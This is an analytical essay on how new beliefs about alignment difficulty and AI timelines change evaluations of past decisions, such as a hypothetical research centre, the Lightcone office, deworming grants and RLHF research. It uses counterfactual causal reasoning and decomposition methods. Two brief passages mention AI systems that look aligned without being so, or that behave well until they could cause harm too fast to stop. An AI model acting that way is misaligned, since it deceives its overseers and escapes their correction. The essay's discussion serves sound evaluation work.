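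Two states may also be too few. If alignment is very easy, AI companies might solve it without a research centre's help. If it is very hard, the centre's work might fail. The centre would then do most of its good if alignment is moderately hard, so that the problem can be solved but only if someone works on it. Suppose that the centre has no effect on the risk of catastrophe if alignment is very easy, lowers it by 0.4 points if alignment is moderately hard, and raises it by 0.1 points if alignment is very hard. Suppose also that the risk in those states is 1%, 40% and 95%.

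| | Very easy | Moderately hard | Very hard | Total risk | Centre's expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist's credences | 0% | 10% | 90% | 89.5% | +0.05 |
| Moderate's credences | 20% | 60% | 20% | 43.2% | −0.22 |
| Optimist's credences | 90% | 10% | 0% | 4.9% | −0.04 |

The moderate rates the centre more highly than the pessimist or the optimist does. Someone who moves from pessimism to moderation should therefore rate it much more highly than before, and someone who moves from moderation to optimism should rate it lower, although total risk falls by around 40 points in both cases. Knowing only that someone has become more optimistic is not enough to predict whether their rating will rise or fall. That depends on which states they used to believe in and which they believe in now.

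A decision cannot have added more risk than now exists, so someone can consistently believe that a past decision added 10 percentage points if they put total risk at 80%, but not if they put it at 5%. A critic who sharply lowers their estimate of total risk may therefore have to withdraw a claim that a decision did enormous harm, though they could still claim that it did moderate harm. A decision can, however, have reduced risk by more than the current total, because the risk without it might have been far higher than it is now.

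### When the effect estimates change too

So far the funder has changed only the credences. People who change their minds about alignment often revise D(s) too, sometimes for the same reason. For example, evidence that alignment is easy may also be evidence that companies would have managed it without the centre.

In the example with two states, the funder might also revise its estimate of the centre's effect in the easy state from −0.3 points to −0.1. With 10% credence in hard alignment, the expected effect would then be 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.08 points. It was +0.02 under the funder's old view, so it would have changed by −0.10. The funder might want to know how much of that change comes from the new credences and how much from the new estimate of the centre's effect.

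The amount of change attributed to each update depends on which the funder makes first. If the funder updates the credences first, the expected effect goes from +0.02 to −0.26, and then to −0.08 with the new effect estimate. If the funder updates the effect estimate first, the expected effect goes from +0.02 to +0.06, and then to −0.08 with the new credences.

| Order of calculation | Part from new credences | Part from new effect estimates | Total change |
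|---|---|---|---|
| Credences first | −0.28 | +0.18 | −0.10 |
| Effect estimates first | −0.14 | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| Average of the two | −0.21 | +0.11 | −0.10 |

The parts differ because the effect of each change depends on the other. Cutting the easy-state benefit by 0.2 points lowers the estimate by 0.18 points for someone with 90% credence in that state (0.9 × 0.2), but by only 0.04 points for someone with 20% credence (0.2 × 0.2). Likewise, a shift of 70 percentage points in credence has twice the effect when the benefits in the two states differ by 0.4 points as when they differ by 0.2. Neither order of calculation is the correct one, so a funder who reports that "most of my change of heart comes from optimism about alignment" should say how they calculated this.

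Demographers have the same problem when they compare death rates. One town may have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of any given age die more often there. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such a difference into a part due to the make-up of the populations and a part due to the rates within each group. In the research centre example, the funder's old and new views correspond to the two towns, the states to the age groups, the credences to the share of people in each age group, and the effects D(s) to the death rate at each age.

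Kitagawa weighted each part by the average of the two populations, which gives −0.21 and +0.11 for the centre. In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca separately published a version that uses regression, a statistical technique for estimating how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once. Oaxaca used it to estimate how much of the gap between men's and women's wages in the United States reflected discrimination.

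Some researchers now call the whole family the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, consider the combined name misleading because Kitagawa's method is a special case of the later Oaxaca-Blinder method. The two give identical results when the outcome is yes-or-no, such as death, the explanatory characteristics are categories, such as age groups, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. The centre's effects are not rates, since they can be negative, so the example strictly belongs with the more general method, although the arithmetic is the same.

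Oaxaca and Sierminska explain that an analyst can also take one of the two groups as the standard, or add a third part for the interaction between the differences. If the funder takes the old view as the standard, changing only the credences contributes −0.28 and changing only the effect estimate contributes +0.04. The remaining +0.14 arises only because both changed. This three-part version is longer, but it doesn't assign the joint part to either cause.

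None of these versions explains why the funder's views changed. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, an analysis of ethnic and gender gaps in the United Kingdom, similarly notes that the regression method does not assume that any characteristic lies on a causal path to the outcome. A single experiment might have produced both the funder's new credences and the new effect estimate.

The split also depends on which facts the funder lists as states. Suppose that, when alignment is easy, the centre removes 0.5 points of risk if its researchers are careful and adds 0.1 points if they are careless. A funder who thinks there is a two-thirds chance that they are careful will estimate the easy-state effect at −0.3. If the funder lowers that chance to one-third, the estimate becomes −0.1. The estimate of the centre's effect has changed only because the funder has a new credence about its staff.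 If the funder had listed "easy alignment, careful researchers" and "easy alignment, careless researchers" as separate states, the entire change of −0.10 would have come from new credences.

### What each side of the office dispute has to assume

The argument over the Berkeley office has the same ambiguity. If the states describe only how hard alignment is, Habryka's loss of trust in the community lowered his estimate of the office's value in each state, whereas Noosphere89 came to think one state more likely and the other less likely. Even if each accepted the other's new belief, they could still disagree about the office unless they also agreed on how its effect varied with the difficulty of alignment.

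Noosphere89 has to make assumptions about how much good and harm the office could do, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that hard alignment almost always ends in catastrophe and easy alignment almost never does, so that credence in doom is about equal to credence in hard alignment. Noosphere89's credence in hard alignment then fell from 80% to at most 10%. Suppose also that the office did harm if alignment is hard and good if it is easy. At 10%, the change of view turns the office from harmful to helpful if the good in the easy case is between one-ninth of the harm in the hard case and four times that harm. If the good is more than four times the harm, Noosphere89 should have approved of the office even as a pessimist. If the good is less than one-ninth of the harm, the office still counts as harmful at 10%.

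That is a wide range, so the inference is not far-fetched, provided that the office lowers the risk when alignment is easy. Noosphere89 also called the impact "massive", which requires a large benefit when alignment is easy. However confident someone is that alignment is easy, the expected benefit cannot exceed the benefit in the scenario where the office did the most good.

Habryka and Pace need a different premise. If they reject Noosphere89's optimism, they can argue that alignment is probably hard, and that the harm the office did if alignment is hard outweighs any good it did if alignment is easy. If they accept the optimism and still think the office raised the risk, they have to argue that it did so even if alignment is easy. Some of the reasons they gave in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* would support that claim better than others.

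Habryka worried that training models on human feedback makes unaligned systems look aligned, so people stop taking the problem seriously. Such training would do much less damage if alignment is easy, because a system that looked aligned would usually be aligned. Pace complained that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appeared from a distance to have "disastrously optimistic views" about how easy alignment would be. That optimism is justified if alignment is easy. A reader who shares Noosphere89's view of the technology should therefore give both reasons less weight.

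Habryka's doubts about the character of Anthropic's leaders depend less on how hard alignment is. He wrote that he was only slightly better at judging their character than that of FTX's leaders, and that without such trust Anthropic was just another competitor in an arms race. Easy alignment does not remove this worry and might make it worse, because untrustworthy people could do great harm with an AI system that reliably did what they intended. Easy alignment would only partly weaken his belief that humanity benefits from more time. Extra years are worth less if researchers need fewer of them to solve alignment, but governments could still use the time to prepare for other dangers.

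Lightcone's later choices also suggest that its staff had changed their minds mainly about whom the office served. The organisation went on to run another venue, Lighthaven, and a general view that offices are harmful would have counted against doing so. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a reader asked how Lighthaven could be a priority if the office might have been harmful. Lightcone replied that it charges for most things at Lighthaven, chooses the programmes more selectively and has some 10 to 20 permanent residents, far fewer than the office had. Pace added that the team had never concluded that physical meeting places were unimportant, although it had come to regret investing in the community around the office.

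### Shorter timelines and health grants

A new view of AI can change the estimated value of decisions that had nothing to do with AI. The formula still applies if the states are the possible dates when AI transforms the world and D(s) measures whatever good the decision was meant to do, such as raising people's incomes.

The charity evaluator GiveWell has modelled the benefits of deworming, the treatment of children for parasitic worms, as a small rise in their adult income that begins about eight years after treatment and lasts for 40 years. If AI transforms the economy 20 years after treatment, the last 28 years of that extra income may never arrive, or may hardly matter because everyone has become much richer. The expected effect of a deworming grant therefore falls as its funder comes to expect such a transformation sooner, even if no one involved in the grant was thinking about AI.

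Analysts usually apply a discount rate to future benefits, which reduces their value by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. GiveWell (2020) chose 4% a year. Of this, 1.7 percentage points reflect the expectation that people will be richer in future and so gain less from extra money, and 0.9 points allow for benefits that compound over time, such as lower stress and better nutrition. The other 1.4 points cover the chance that an upheaval, such as a catastrophe or major economic change, prevents the benefits from arriving.

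*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that 1.4 points is too low because transformative AI (TAI) is such an upheaval. It uses two forecasts from 2022. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI timelines, gave a 50% chance of TAI by 2040, 18 years away. If the chance is the same each year, this implies 3.8% a year, because a 96.2% chance of no TAI each year leaves about a 50% chance of none after 18 years. A survey of 738 experts gave a median date of 2059, which implies 1.9% a year. After rough allowances for other upheavals, the essay estimates total discount rates of 7% and 5%.

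Joshi, writing for the charity analysts SoGive, reached 4.8%, mainly by adding more for catastrophic risks. These seemingly small differences have large effects on deworming:

| Annual discount rate | Basis | Fall in deworming's estimated value, compared with a 4% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | Joshi's estimate | About 15% |
| 5% | Transformative AI as likely as not by 2059 | 19% |
| 7% | Transformative AI as likely as not by 2040 | 45–46% |

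The effects are large because discounting compounds. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a benefit that arrives after 48 years keeps about 15% of its value, while at 7% it keeps about 4%.

The essay acknowledges that a constant annual rate is a crude model of AI timelines, since the chance of a transformation is probably lower in the first few years than later. A more basic objection is that a health grant's benefits need not end when transformative AI arrives. Commenters on the essay pointed out that years might pass before the technology greatly affected the poorest countries. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* gives reasons to expect that these countries will benefit late or even be harmed. AI will not by itself reform corrupt elites, and automation in rich countries may deprive poor countries of the low-wage manufacturing through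 which they have most reliably grown. If those countries stay poor, extra income in 2050 could matter as much as GiveWell assumed.

A higher discount rate affects grants that save lives differently. GiveWell does not discount the deaths a programme prevents, so that part of its estimates stays the same. One commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued that shorter timelines could make saving a life more valuable, because a child who survives malaria today might live to benefit from much better medicine. But the child could also die in an AI catastrophe, which would reduce the value of the grant. Joshi thinks GiveWell applies the risk of catastrophe inconsistently across different kinds of benefit.

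A lower estimate does not always change a decision. When a reader asked about much steeper discounting, GiveWell replied that a 10% discount rate would reduce the estimated income benefits of all four of its top charities, but that it did not expect the list to change. Much of these charities' estimated value comes from preventing deaths. Deworming would look less cost-effective because its benefits come later.

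Timelines also affect how quickly a funder should spend. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. According to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the main reason was that it expected more money to be available for such programmes in future, and rapid progress in AI was a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving generally expects that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for global health donations. A funder with that view has a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. By the same reasoning, a past decision to save health money for the 2040s now looks worse than it did to someone who expected AI to change little by then.

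Other old decisions look better if timelines are short. One participant in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, another discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons. This does only modest good while most would-be attackers lack the knowledge to build a weapon. If AI supplies that knowledge, the ingredients become the main obstacle, and restricting them does far more good. Mousa, who works at Coefficient Giving, describes a similar possibility in medicine. If AI speeds up drug discovery much more than drug testing, clinical trials will be in short supply. A grant that built up trial facilities in a poor country ten years ago would then have a higher expected effect than its funder had reason to think.

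A change in AI timelines affects an old grant less than a new one, because some of the old grant's benefits have already arrived. In GiveWell's model, children dewormed through a 2010 grant began earning more in about 2018 and would continue to do so until about 2058. If a funder becomes convinced that AI will make the extra income worthless from 2038, the grant loses the last 20 of its 40 years of benefits. An identical grant made in 2026 would start producing benefits in 2034 and lose 36 of its 40 years.

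## Separating what a decision caused from what was learned later

The example so far leaves out why the funder of the imaginary research centre became more optimistic about alignment. The evidence that changes people's minds often arrives after a decision and partly because of it. If safety methods start to do well in tests, that is some reason to think alignment is easy, but the centre's researchers may have helped produce the result. The funder then has to work out what the result shows about alignment, whether the centre caused it, and how the centre changed the risk of catastrophe.

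*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) distinguishes estimating what an intervention is likely to do from finding out whether an earlier event caused an outcome already observed. It traces the distinction to John Stuart Mill in 1843 and argues that each problem needs its own tools.

### Pearl's three steps

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a general procedure for working out what would have happened if something had gone differently. It requires a causal model, which specifies how each event depends on other events and on background facts that the model does not explain. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives three steps:

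1. Abduction: use all the evidence, including evidence that arrived after the decision, to update the probabilities of the background facts.
2. Action: change the decision in the model.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome from the updated background facts and the changed decision.

Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, describes a game in which a player wins a dollar for correctly guessing how a fair coin lands and loses a dollar otherwise. If the player guesses heads and wins, we can infer that the coin landed heads (abduction). If we then change the guess to tails (action), the player loses (prediction). The choice of guess therefore made a difference of two dollars, although anyone who used only the information available before the toss would conclude that it made none, because both guesses had a 50% chance of winning.

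Later evidence belongs in the first step because it can reveal facts that would have been the same whichever way the decision went. In *Counterfactuals*, the philosopher Edgington (2008) imagines a traveller whose car breaks down on the way to the airport. The traveller tells the mechanic, "If I had caught that plane I'd be halfway to Paris by now." The mechanic, who has just heard on the radio that the plane crashed, replies that the traveller would be dead. Edgington assumes that the crash was a rare accident and that one more passenger would not have affected it, so the mechanic is right even though nobody could have predicted the crash.

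Edgington's rule starts from the chances as they stood when the traveller could still have caught the plane, then adds any later facts that matter to the outcome and don't causally depend on catching it. Ahmed notes in *Out of the Closet* that examples like these appear to refute a simpler theory, which uses only the earlier chances. For example, if someone bets on heads while a coin is in the air and it lands tails, it seems plainly true that a bet on tails would have won.

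Facts that the decision did influence can also go into the first step, provided that the model includes the influence. But those facts might have been different had the decision gone the other way. Pearl illustrates this with two sentences about President Kennedy's assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because they know that Kennedy was killed. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", because in that case Kennedy might have lived.

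### A good test result

Before any tests, the funder is 80% confident that alignment is hard, and the centre's expected effect is +0.02 percentage points (+0.1 if alignment is hard, −0.3 if easy). Safety methods then do well in tests. The table gives the probability of that result, again with invented figures.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy | Overall, at 80% credence in hard |
|---|---|---|---|
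| With the centre | 40% | 80% | 48% |
| Without the centre | 30% | 70% | 38% |

The centre did exist, so the funder should use the top row for abduction. The probability that the tests go well and alignment is hard is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the probability that they go well and alignment is easy is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The funder's credence in hard alignment therefore falls to 0.32 / 0.48, or about 67%. For the other two steps, the funder removes the centre from the model and recomputes the risk in each state. The centre's expected effect on risk is now 0.67 × 0.1 + 0.33 × (−0.3) = −0.03 points, so the centre looks slightly helpful.

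The same evidence lowers total risk from 77% to 65%, but the estimate of what the centre did changes by only about 0.05 points.

If the funder forgets that the centre influenced the tests and uses the bottom row, credence in hard alignment falls to 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%, and the expected effect comes out at −0.05 points. This overstates the centre's benefit by about two-fifths. Without the centre, a good result would be 2.3 times as likely if alignment is easy as if it is hard. With the centre, it is only twice as likely, so it is weaker evidence that alignment is easy. The same mistake would have understated the centre's benefit if the centre had improved the chances of a good result only when alignment is easy, because the result would then have been stronger evidence of easy alignment.

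Another mistake is to estimate the centre's effect by comparing a world that had the centre and a good result with one that had a good result but no centre. Total risk is 65% in the first and about 62% in the second, but the centre adds at most 0.1 percentage points whether alignment is hard or easy. The gap appears because a good result without the centre's help is stronger evidence that alignment is easy, so alignment is 67% likely to be hard in the first world and 63% likely in the second.

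Medical researchers can make the same mistake by comparing only the patients who survive. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that a treatment may save more weak patients than the alternative does. Its survivors are then weaker on average than those in the other group, which can make a good treatment look bad. In general, comparing cases that share a later result measures a treatment's effect only if the treatment did not change that result.

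### Whether the good result needed the centre

The centre's staff may also want credit for the test result itself. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a supposed cause, given that both happened. Here, that is the probability that the tests would have gone badly without the centre, given that the centre existed and the tests went well.

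In 100 imagined histories, alignment is hard in 80 and easy in 20. The tests go well in 48 of the 100 with the centre and in 38 without it. If the centre never prevents a good result, those 38 are all among the 48, and the good results in the other ten depend on the centre. The probability of necessity is therefore (0.48 − 0.38) / 0.48, or about 21%. It is 25% if alignment is hard and 12.5% if alignment is easy, because a good result is more likely without the centre when alignment is easy.

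The calculation assumes that the centre never prevents a good result, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Without it, 21% is only the minimum probability of necessity. The assumption might be false, because the centre could have hired someone who would have made the crucial discovery elsewhere. If the centre prevented a good result in five of the 100 histories, only 33 of the 48 good results would have happened anyway, and the probability of necessity would rise to 15/48, or 31%.

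The maximum is 79%. When alignment is easy, the tests would have gone badly without the centre in only six of the 20 histories, so at most six good results needed it. When alignment is hard, all 32 good results might have needed it, bringing the maximum to 38 of the 48 good results. If the funder had only the overall figures of 48% and 38%, the maximum would be 100%. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) likewise shows that knowing the characteristics of individual cases can narrow the range.

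The 21% figure also assumes that there is no confounding, meaning that nothing influenced both the existence of the centre and the test result. Suppose the funder got the 38% figure by looking at research fields without a centre, but funders tend to set up centres in fields that are already doing well. If this field would have had a 43% chance of a good result without the centre, the probability of necessity falls to 5/48, or about 10%. Tian and Pearl give a correction for confounding, but it requires an independent estimate of what happens without the cause, for example from an experiment, and a funder that has set up one centre has no such experiment.

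According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure to a hazard more than doubled the risk of harm. Without confounding, a doubled risk means a probability of necessity of at least 50%, which meets the legal standard of "more probable than not". The centre made a good result only about 1.3 times as likely, so it would fail this test. Failing the test shows that the centre was probably unnecessary only if monotonicity also holds. Otherwise, the probability of necessity could be as high as 79%.

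Several contributors can each be necessary for the same result, just as a fire needs both a match and oxygen, so their probabilities of necessity can add up to more than 100%. A 21% probability of necessity therefore does not mean that the centre deserves 21% of the credit. The figure also does not show whether the good result made a catastrophe less likely.

### When the result itself changes the risk

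So far, the test result has only been evidence of how hard alignment is. But AI companies might act on it. The centre would then affect the final outcome through the result, and the funder would have to revise its estimate of the centre's effect in each state as well as its credences.

Suppose that if alignment is easy, a good result leads companies to adopt methods that work, which lowers the risk by one point. If alignment is hard, the same result gives companies false confidence and raises the risk by one point. The centre makes a good result ten percentage points more likely in either case, so on average this influence lowers the risk by 0.1 points if alignment is easy and raises it by 0.1 points if alignment is hard. Suppose also that the centre's other work lowers the risk by 0.2 points if alignment is easy and has no effect if alignment is hard. The totals are −0.3 and +0.1, as before,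 so the expected effect before the tests is still +0.02.

Once the funder knows that the tests went well, it should no longer use the average contribution of this path. It should instead multiply the effect of a good result by the probability that this result would not have happened without the centre, again assuming that the centre never prevents a good result.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
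|---|---|---|
| Credence after the good result | 67% | 33% |
| Probability that the result needed the centre | 25% | 12.5% |
| Effect through the result, in percentage points | +0.25 | −0.125 |
| Effect of the centre's other work | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total effect of the centre | +0.25 | −0.325 |

The expected effect is now 0.67 × 0.25 + 0.33 × (−0.325) = +0.06 points. When the result was only evidence, the expected effect was −0.03, so the centre looked helpful. The centre now looks more harmful than it did before the tests, because alignment is still twice as likely to be hard as easy, and if it is hard, there is a one-in-four chance that the centre caused a dangerously reassuring result. More generally, as *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) points out, the average effect of an action among cases with a particular outcome can have the opposite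 sign from its average effect overall.

An evaluator who holds the test result fixed when removing the centre will err in the other direction. The calculation then counts only the centre's other work and omits everything the centre did by changing the result. It gives an expected effect of 0.33 × (−0.2) = −0.07 points.

Pearl (2015), in *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables*, gives a parallel from education. Suppose schooling raises salaries only by increasing skill. Among equally skilled people, those with more schooling earn no more than those with less, so schooling seems to have no effect on pay. But if people now at that skill level had gone to school for longer, some of them would be more skilled and earn more. When judging a past decision, the question is likewise what would have happened if the decision had been different.

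Uncertainty about whether a decision caused an outcome grows when there are several steps between them. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) considers an action that raises the probability of an intermediate event from 30% to 60%. That event raises the probability of the final outcome from 20% to 80%, and the action affects the outcome only through the event. Even when all three are known to have occurred, the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the action could be anything from 37.5% to 100%. If the action never prevents the event and the event never prevents the outcome, that probability is exactly 37.5%. An organisation that knows what happened after a decision may therefore still be unable to say how much of it the decision caused.

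### Later decisions by other people

The companies in the example decided for themselves how to respond to the tests. When imagining a history without the centre, an evaluator should keep a company's decision the same only if the company would have made it anyway, as it would if it had settled its plans before the centre opened and never heard of its work. If the company changed its plans because of the centre, the change is one of the centre's consequences, even though the company acted freely.

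Evaluators are often unsure whether a decision caused a later event, and can then use the probability of necessity. Suppose a company released a dangerous model that added 0.5 points to the risk, and the release was 60% likely with the centre and 50% likely without it. On the same assumptions as before, the probability that the release would not have happened without the centre is 0.1 / 0.6, or 17%. The centre's expected contribution through the release is 17% of 0.5 points, or about 0.08. Assuming the release would have happened anyway would make this contribution zero, and blaming the centre for the whole release would make it 0.5. If the funder's effect estimates already allowed for such releases, the funder should replace that allowance with the 0.08 to avoid counting part of the harm twice.

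*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) is about predicting what would have happened if a self-driving car had acted differently while everyone else on the road moved as they did. As in Pearl's method, the first step is to infer the situation from what happened afterwards, and the second is to change the car's action. Holding other people's behaviour fixed makes sense for a pedestrian who never noticed the car, but not for a driver who braked because the car swerved. Organisations usually want others to respond to what they do, so they can rarely assume that everyone else's behaviour would have stayed the same for long.

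*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) formalises this distinction by separating changes that occur before other people choose their strategies, when they can still adapt, from changes that occur afterwards. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to changes that only some of the people involved can see. For example, a funder's public announcement of a grant could affect every rival organisation's plans, whereas a confidential grant could at first affect only those who knew about it.

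An evaluator can also split a decision's effect according to whose choices it passed through. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides an action's total effect into the part that operates through others' later actions and the part that operates through changes in their surroundings. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) isolates the part that passes through chosen individuals. In its medical example, an early action can change what a clinician does later, and a method that blocks this influence misses part of the effect. A funder could report how much of the centre's effect came through AI companies' choices. The split may help assign responsibility, but it doesn't change the total effect.

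Some later events could not have happened without the decision being judged. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, for example, came with a board seat that Open Philanthropy later lost. An evaluator asking what would have happened without the grant can't hold that loss fixed, because there would have been no seat to lose. An organisation's later choices may also depend on earlier ones, as when a first grant makes a second possible. Anyone judging the first grant should say whether they mean that grant alone, followed by whatever the funder was likely to do next, or the whole series.

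### Skill and luck in reinforcement learning

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives rewards. The agent has to work out which actions led to a reward, a task called credit assignment. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, propose using later events to separate the agent's skill from its luck.

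"Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" gives the example of Alice, who is new in town and joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. Many learning methods compare the result with a baseline, the average result the agent could have expected beforehand. Alice didn't know Megan, so she would have expected to win half the time, which makes the baseline 0. The win is one point above the baseline, so the method reinforces everything Alice did, including her mistakes.

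Mesnard and colleagues would include Megan's ability in the baseline, even though Alice learned about it only during the game. If a team with Megan wins 95% of the time, the baseline becomes 0.9 and the win exceeds it by only 0.1, so Alice rightly learns almost nothing from the game. The baseline can include Megan's ability because Alice's play did not affect it.

In general, the later information must be statistically independent of the action, given what the agent knew when it acted. Mesnard and colleagues prove that under this condition the method is still correct on average, and that the gap between the reward and the baseline varies no more than it would without the later information. To find suitable information, one part of their system searches the record of an episode for anything that helps predict the reward. A second part predicts the action from what the first part finds, and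 training penalises the first part when those predictions improve.

When the researchers relaxed this penalty in a simple choice task, performance fell sharply. If the later information includes the action, the baseline can use it to predict the reward, so the reward is never better or worse than expected. The agent then attributes every reward to luck and learns nothing, which the researchers compare to learned helplessness. Even with the penalty, the agent did worse than usual when the task involved almost no luck, because a little information about the action still leaked into the baseline.

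The method did well where luck made the effects of important actions hard to see. In one task, the agent had to pick up a key, collect apples of unpredictable value in a second room, and then use the key to open a door for a small reward. A standard method needed about three billion steps of experience to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. The new method solved the task quickly and consistently. In another test, which mixed several tasks, the new method mastered all of them in under 500 million steps, while the standard method still failed the harder ones after two billion.

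*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests a newer method in a 100-step game. The agent's first move leads either to a branch where its last move determines the reward or to a branch where chance does. The method correctly gave the last move no credit on the chance branch. An older method that also uses hindsight failed because both branches end with the same observation.

### Whether the method works for one-off choices

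Mesnard and colleagues tested their method only on simulated tasks that an agent could repeat many times, but an organisation usually makes a major decision once. An evaluator can still use the condition about later information as a useful check, by asking whether a later fact gives any clue to which way the decision went.

The research centre's test result fails this check, because someone who was 50% confident that the centre existed should become 56% confident after learning only that the tests had gone well. But suppose the good result came from a laboratory that the centre could not have influenced, and had a 30% chance of occurring if alignment is hard and a 70% chance if it is easy. That result would pass, and the funder would be right to lower its credence in hard alignment to 63% and put the centre's effect at −0.05 points, although these figures were wrong when the centre had influenced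 the tests.

Mesnard and colleagues discard every later fact that fails the check so that they don't have to model the environment, but this can discard useful evidence. If the funder discarded the original test result, it would continue to think that the centre had raised the risk by 0.02 points. If the funder can say how the centre influenced the tests, Pearl's steps let it keep the result, and the estimate changes to −0.03. For a single decision, Pearl's procedure therefore seems better when people can agree on a model. When they can't, it is reasonable to rely only on evidence that the decision could not have influenced.

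A funder that has set up only one centre can't use the learning algorithm, which discovers which facts are independent of an action by comparing a great many episodes. The funder has to argue from its knowledge of causes instead, and may argue in its own favour. For instance, managers might blame a project's failure on bad luck because two researchers resigned, when the managers' own decisions had driven them out. A funder with hundreds of past applications can check whether the events it calls luck were equally common among the applicants it funded and those it turned down.

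Pearl's coin game illustrates a deeper difficulty. The baseline can include how the coin lands, because that is independent of the guess. A player who guessed heads and won then gets full credit for the guess, and the method counts this as skill. The error averages out over thousands of games, because the same guess loses just as often, but it remains in a single game. For a single organisational choice, the method can therefore at best estimate what the choice did in the circumstances that actually arose, and cannot show that the people who made it were skilful.

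In the dispute over the Berkeley office, the collapse of FTX comes close to passing the check, since the office is unlikely to have caused it. An evaluator imagining a history without the office can therefore keep the collapse in it. Pace's observation that few new projects came out of the office fails the check, because it describes the office's own results. Noosphere89's evidence is harder to classify. Part of it came from experimental alignment research, and on the favourable reading of the argument, Lightcone had helped to bring people into that work. If so, Noosphere89 should make the same kind of correction as the funder who settled on 67% rather than 63%. The correction would probably be tiny, since one office can have had only a small influence on a whole field's findings. For the same reason, Lightcone could claim very little credit for those findings.

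## What would have happened otherwise

We can do the arithmetic for the imaginary research centre because the example includes the risk of catastrophe without the centre. Nobody can look up that figure for a real organisation. Two people can agree about what an organisation did and how hard alignment is, and still disagree about whether it helped, because they imagine different histories without it. Most public disputes about whether people who worry about AI have made things better or worse are of this kind.

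Replaceability is the extent to which somebody else would have done the same thing. If another laboratory would have published the same method in the same week, publishing it made almost no difference. Replaceability reduces credit as well as blame, so researchers who say that rivals would soon have found a risky method must accept that the rivals would soon have found its safety benefits too.

Often somebody else would have done the same thing later, so the organisation only sped it up. Suppose a discovery draws an extra $10 billion a year into AI. If rivals would have made it six months later, the discoverer's effect is $5 billion of investment, however long the extra investment continues. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that rivals would have taken six months and a 20% chance that they would have taken five years. The expected delay is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 years, so the expected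 effect is $14 billion, of which $10 billion comes from the less likely case. Two people who both think that somebody else would probably have made the discovery soon can therefore have very different estimates of its expected effect.

The answer also depends on how much a person includes in "the decision". Suppose members of one movement founded two laboratories that were close to the same discovery, and either would have made it without the other. The founders of each can truthfully say that the discovery would have happened without their laboratory. But if nobody outside the movement was close, it would not have happened so soon without the movement.

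### Training models on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that get high predicted ratings. Many researchers count this as alignment work because it makes a model do more of what people want. It also makes the model a better product, which is why Habryka listed it among the harms that worried him when Lightcone closed its office.

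Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, helped develop the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends that work. He thinks the simplest plausible plan for alignment is for people, perhaps with help from AI, to judge a model's actions and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected problems with this plan, because people can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a model might behave well until it could do harm too fast for anyone to stop it. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they took no interest in these deeper problems. A working version would let people study how the plan fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge,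 also build on it.

Christiano did not think the work had sped up AI much. Developers could do nearly as well by training a model to imitate good answers, so RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income at the time. As it came to matter more, it also became more certain that somebody would develop it. He expected part of any slowdown from avoiding RLHF to be temporary. People would underestimate AI for longer, then rush to invest once they saw their mistake, which he thought would cancel most of the benefit of the delay. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten, and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

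Habryka replied in the comments that he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. His best guess was that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF, and that by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. He also doubted that others would have developed the method. Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system, and it employed many of the same people.

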